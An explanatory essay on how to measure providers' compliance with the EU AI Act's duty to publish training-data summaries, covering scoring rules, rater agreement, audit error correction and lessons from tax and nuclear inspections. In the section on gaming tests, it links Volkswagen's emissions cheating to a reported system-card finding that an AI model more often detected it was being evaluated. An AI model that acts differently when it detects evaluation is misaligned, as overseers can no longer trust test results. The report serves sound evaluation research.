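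Free and open-source models need a summary too. Models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 don't need one until August 2027. Versions of a model can share a summary if its content would be identical for each, and a company that modifies someone else's model may have to describe only the data it added. A useful list therefore includes each model's release date, its estimated compute, any model it is based on and the summary that covers it. Outsiders often won't find all of this information, so they should group the models that may not need a summary separately and calculate the compliance rate with and without them.

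### What providers have published so far

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) carried out the main study of this duty, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. In January 2026 they found only four summaries labelled as such, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), they suggested that these companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

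The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin to which two of the three belong, has continued the count. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the figures for five days after fines became possible, and the group's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives them for early December.

| Date | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one | Summaries as a share of the total |
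|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | – | – |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63% |

The jump between January and August suggests that the prospect of fines made a difference. After August, the number of summaries doubled, but the share of models with one barely changed because the researchers also identified more models without one.

Neither percentage is a true compliance rate. The 80 summaries include those for Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-2, which date from 2023 and don't need one yet. Some summaries cover a whole family of models. The tracker lists no Alibaba models, with or without a summary, though the AI Accountability Lab mentioned the company in August among Chinese developers with recent releases. If 30 unlisted models also needed a summary and had none, the December figure would fall to 51%.

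Even a single model can be hard to classify. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Accountability Lab counts Sol as missing, but accepts that OpenAI might not need a separate summary if it built Sol from Luna.

The researchers also grade the summaries from A+ to F. *Transparency* covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and *usefulness* covers whether people can find and understand it. Grouping the grades in the December tracker gives:

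| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 15 | 11 |
| C | 46 | 26 |
| D or F | 3 | 27 |

Small and open-source developers did best. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness.

### Choosing evidence and writing a scoring rule

Blankvoort and colleagues ask 242 questions about each summary. They score each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, multiply the score by a weight for importance, and leave out questions that don't apply. The results work well for comparing documents but don't measure compliance, because the researchers deliberately treat optional fields as mandatory to reward providers who volunteer more. A provider can therefore lose marks without breaking any rule.

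The totals also depend heavily on how the section scores are combined. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as the average of the section scores, but averaging their published section scores for usefulness gives Hugging Face's SmolLM 70% and the Polish model Bielik 83%. The published totals are 86% for SmolLM and 71% for Bielik, which reverses the order. The totals probably give some sections more weight than others.

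A compliance indicator can use a much shorter list, taken from the mandatory parts of the template. The main evidence is the summary, with an archived copy kept in case the provider changes it.

| Item | Met if the provider |
|---|---|
| Publication | published a summary on the template by the day the model reached the EU market |
| Identity | names every model the summary covers, with release dates |
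| Size | gives a range for each kind of data |
| Public datasets | identifies each large dataset |
| Web pages | names its crawlers, the collection period and the main domains |
| User and synthetic data | states whether it trained on user data or on the output of AI models |
| Rights and illegal content | describes what it did about opt-outs and illegal material |

Raters mark each item as met, not met, not applicable or impossible to tell. A model passes if its provider meets every applicable item. This test is strict because the Act doesn't let providers choose which parts of the template to fill in.

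The rule also has to settle awkward cases in advance. SmolLM's summary named a model that had generated training data, but in the wrong field. A reader can still find the name, so the item should count as met. Bielik's summary referred readers to outside papers for details of its datasets. The template calls for the name of each large dataset and a link to it, so a link alone shouldn't count. The AI Accountability Lab quotes a Microsoft summary stating that the company "may use" a method to filter illegal content. This vague wording doesn't describe anything Microsoft did, so the item is not met.

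The choice of rule can greatly change the compliance rate. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Under the strict rule, every provider that ran its own crawlers would have failed, even though about two-thirds of the listed models had a summary. It is best to publish both figures and the number of failures on each item, so that readers can see whether providers are ignoring the duty or mostly refusing to answer one question.

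### Two independent raters

In the study by Blankvoort and colleagues, one person scored each summary and a second checked the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements. This method catches mistakes, but because the second person already knows the first person's answers, it can't show whether the questions are clear enough for two people to agree independently. Testing that requires two people to score the same summaries separately.

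The percentage of matching answers is a misleading measure of their agreement. Suppose each rater passes 90 of 100 summaries. If they chose at random, they would still agree about 82% of the time, because both would pass 81% and both would fail 1%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

*κ* = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Here *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance. If the raters agreed on 90 of the 100 summaries, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

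In a study by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, two coders separately classified 2,000 project pages and 1,259 *commits* (records of changes to a project). They agreed on 95% of the pages and 98% of the commits, but kappa was slightly lower for the commits (0.89) than for the pages (0.91). Nearly nine in ten commits were irrelevant, so two coders would have agreed on most of them by chance.

The raters can then discuss their differences and settle on one answer, but they should publish the kappa for their original answers. Low agreement on an item usually means the item needs rewriting. High agreement doesn't prove the answers are right, because both raters may misread the template in the same way.

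### Does a published summary show a true one?

A summary can pass every item even if its answers are false, which is the main threat to the indicator's construct validity. Blankvoort and colleagues scored "correctness", among other qualities, but they worked only from the documents. They could spot an answer that was in the wrong field or didn't address the question, but not a dataset that the provider had left out. Similarly, under the Commission's notice, the AI Office may verify that a provider has completed the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

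Testing a model provides only weak evidence about what its provider left out of a list of training sources. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can memorise a text without ever repeating it. A novel that the model can't recite may therefore still have been in its training data. Reciting the novel is a good reason to ask questions, though models have occasionally reproduced passages that were not in their data. Testers also need to know what to look for, so they can't show that the list is complete.

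Researchers can check the indicator on models whose training data are public. They could compare each summary with the data and see whether the summaries that pass are also the accurate ones. A poor result would be strong evidence against the indicator, but a good one would be less informative because developers who publish their data have little reason to hide anything in a summary.

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even an accurate list of contents reveals too little, because it doesn't explain why developers chose those data. For example, crawlers can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites, and outsiders don't know how the leading companies' crawlers select pages. This is a fair criticism of the duty, but leaving out those reasons does not breach Article 53(1)(d), so the indicator should not record it as a breach.

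### Correcting for inspectors' errors

Suppose 200 models are in scope and reviewers, reading only the public documents, flag 40 of them (20%) as breaches. Some flags will be wrong, and some false summaries will look accurate. Correcting the 20% for these errors requires the reviewers' *sensitivity*, which is the share of real breaches they flag, and their *specificity*, which is the share of compliant models they do not flag.

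To estimate them, the AI Office could choose 60 of the 200 models at random and audit them fully, with access to the providers' training records. Suppose it gets these results:

| | Audit finds a breach | Audit finds no breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers had flagged it | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Reviewers had not flagged it | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| Total | 20 | 40 | 60 |

The reviewers flagged 10 of the 20 breaches, so sensitivity is 0.5. They left alone 38 of the 40 compliant models, so specificity is 0.95. The correction is:

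true breach rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these figures, (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.45, or 33%. The numerator removes the false alarms, and the denominator scales up the rest to allow for missed breaches.

The estimate depends heavily on both sensitivity and specificity. If specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the estimate would fall to 25%. If it were 0.80, the estimate would be zero, because false alarms alone could explain every flag. An audit of 60 models is too small to distinguish between such values, since a result of 10 out of 20 is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.73.

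The two kinds of error also have different costs. A missed breach leaves the harm uncorrected, while a false alarm causes unnecessary repairs, which is why Marino and Lane put avoiding missed breaches first. (They call a wrongly passed system a "false positive", whereas in the usual language of inspections it would be a false negative.)

### What tax authorities learned from random audits

Tax authorities have used random audits for decades. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) normally audits returns that look suspicious, so the errors it finds there are not representative of taxpayers in general. For its research programme, it picks returns at random, examines them more thoroughly, and uses the results to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. It estimated the 2022 gap at $696 billion, so people paid about 85% of their tax on time.

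Even thorough auditors miss some noncompliance. After a study of 1976 returns, the IRS estimated that for every dollar of unreported income its auditors found without help from third-party records, they missed another $2.28. It later began comparing auditors. If some consistently find more than others on similar returns, the difference helps show how much the others miss. The AI Office could make the same comparison by giving similar models to different audit teams.

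A full audit can therefore be wrong, although audit results are treated as correct in the table of 60 models. If the auditors missed some breaches, the true rate would be higher than 33%.

Random checks are also easy to abandon. Shen and colleagues report that in 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which also regulates food labels, later gave up random sampling. Random audits can embarrass the regulator that pays for them, so a law requiring them would be safer than a regulator's promise to carry them out.

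### Detection goals from nuclear safeguards

A regulator also has to decide how much auditing is enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, first defines the amount it needs to detect. This *significant quantity*, roughly the amount that could be enough for a bomb, is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA then sets a time limit for detection, about a month for material that a country could turn into a weapon quickly. Planners choose a probability of detection, often 90% for the most sensitive material, and calculate how many items inspectors must check to reach that probability.

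A similar goal for Article 53(1)(d) might be a 90% chance of discovering, within six months of a model's release, that the provider left out sources making up 5% of its training data. Suppose the provider stores its data in 500 equal batches, so that 25 of them come from the hidden sources. The number to check is approximately

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*r*))

where *N* is the number of batches, *r* is the number from hidden sources and *β* is the acceptable chance of missing them all. With *N* at 500, *r* at 25 and *β* at 0.1, auditors need to check about 44 batches. If they recognise a hidden source only half the time, they need about 88. Finding sources that make up just 1% of the data would take about 185 checks even if the auditors never made a mistake.

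Training data are harder to account for than nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and see whether the accounts balance, but a provider can delete a batch of data before the auditors arrive and keep a copy elsewhere. Records of the computing power used in training are a partial substitute, because auditors can use them to estimate how many tokens a model of known size was trained on. If the estimate is 20 trillion tokens and the provider's batches contain only 12 trillion, either some batches were used more than once or some data are missing.

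### Tying the result to an action

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists corrective measures among the Commission's powers, alongside fines and requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026. Two days later, Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and had also contacted developers that had not published the training-data form.

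If a single model's summary misses the pass threshold on an item, this can directly trigger a letter from the AI Office setting the provider a deadline to correct it. If the provider doesn't, the AI Office opens a formal case. The indicator shouldn't lead directly to a fine, because raters following a scoring rule can't settle whether a provider broke the law.

The estimate for all models can have its own threshold. For instance, the AI Office could commit to auditing every provider of the most powerful models if the breach rate is clearly above 20%. "Clearly" should mean that the whole margin of error lies above 20%, because full audits are expensive. For something as cheap as a reminder letter, the central estimate would be enough. In the invented example, the results to publish would look like this:

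| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Models clearly in scope | 200 |
| Models that may be in scope | 30 |
| Flagged by reviewers | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Estimated breach rate | 33% |
| 95% interval from auditing only 60 models | 23–43% |
| Central estimate if the 30 doubtful models all comply or are all in breach | 29–42% |

The whole interval is above 20%, so the audits go ahead. The last row is separate because, as with Local Law 144, a larger sample would not show who is in scope. The AI Office should also publish the list of models, the date of the search, the scoring rule and the agreement between raters, so that others can repeat the work.

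### When companies learn the test

If reviewers flag only 10% of models the following year, the correction gives a breach rate of 11%, down from 33%, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity. But providers may have learned what reviewers look for. If reviewers now catch only a quarter of breaches instead of half, the true rate is 25%. The AI Office would need new random audits to tell whether compliance had improved that much or reviewers were missing more breaches.

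This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law is a warning, not an exact prediction. A target for publishing summaries did lead to more summaries, and the public learns more from a mediocre summary than from none.

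The American sociologist Lauren Edelman described how companies can appear to comply with a law without fulfilling its purpose. US civil rights law banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Many responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argues that judges increasingly accepted these as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. Some of the offices did help employees, but knowing that a company had an office was not enough to tell whether it helped.

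There are signs of paper compliance with the AI Act as well. The AI Accountability Lab accuses most providers of trying to "box-tick" their way out of the duty. In the document for Phi-4, Microsoft answered a question about its data by saying it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found statements about compliance or responsibility on about four in five of the relevant Hugging Face pages. These were typically no longer than a paragraph and tended to cover who was responsible rather than how anyone had complied.

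Shen and colleagues point out that candid disclosure can help copyright holders sue. Like New York employers with bad audit results, developers may therefore prefer to risk a penalty rather than disclose candidly. Better templates and training would not change that preference, but larger or more certain fines might.

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cheat on official emissions tests. The software detected test conditions, partly from the movement of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls up. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The cheating began to come to light after researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. AI models can sometimes detect tests too. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) reports that the model showed more signs of detecting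 that it was being evaluated.

### Surprise, variety and inside access

One remedy is for the AI Office to give less warning, by keeping secret which models and which parts of a summary it will audit and allowing only a few days to produce the records. But even a surprise inspection doesn't guarantee access to the evidence. The law firm Sorainen (2026) describes an unannounced inspection of the online retailer Temu in Ireland in December 2025, under EU rules on foreign subsidies. The Commission's preliminary view is that Temu failed to supply information and documents about its organisation, IT systems and business records.

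Another remedy is to use several measures that a company can't easily influence at once. Website owners keep logs of visiting crawlers, which researchers could compare with the crawlers and dates listed in a company's summary. Firms that license data could confirm what they sold. Tax figures show how much such third parties can help. The IRS estimates that Americans fail to report about 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but 55% of income with little or no outside reporting.

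Each of these measures has gaps. A company's crawler may visit a site without the company using the pages for training, and a disguised crawler may not show up in the logs. Changing the measures every year makes them harder to game but also makes it harder to see whether compliance is improving. A sensible compromise is to keep a few items fixed and vary the rest.

Inside access could provide better evidence than any of these. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of the evaluation organisation METR. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

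OpenAI described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisation to delay publication.

These assessors specialise in the safety and inner workings of models, not in copyright. But someone with similar access could compare a summary with the provider's data, as a full audit requires. The comparison with bank examiners overstates the assessors' authority, because bank examiners get their powers from law, while the AI companies granted this access voluntarily and chose whom to admit. Companies are also especially likely to call training data confidential. Published reports should therefore mark where a company has removed something. Otherwise, readers who find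 no criticism of the training data can't tell whether the assessors found no problems or found some they couldn't publish.
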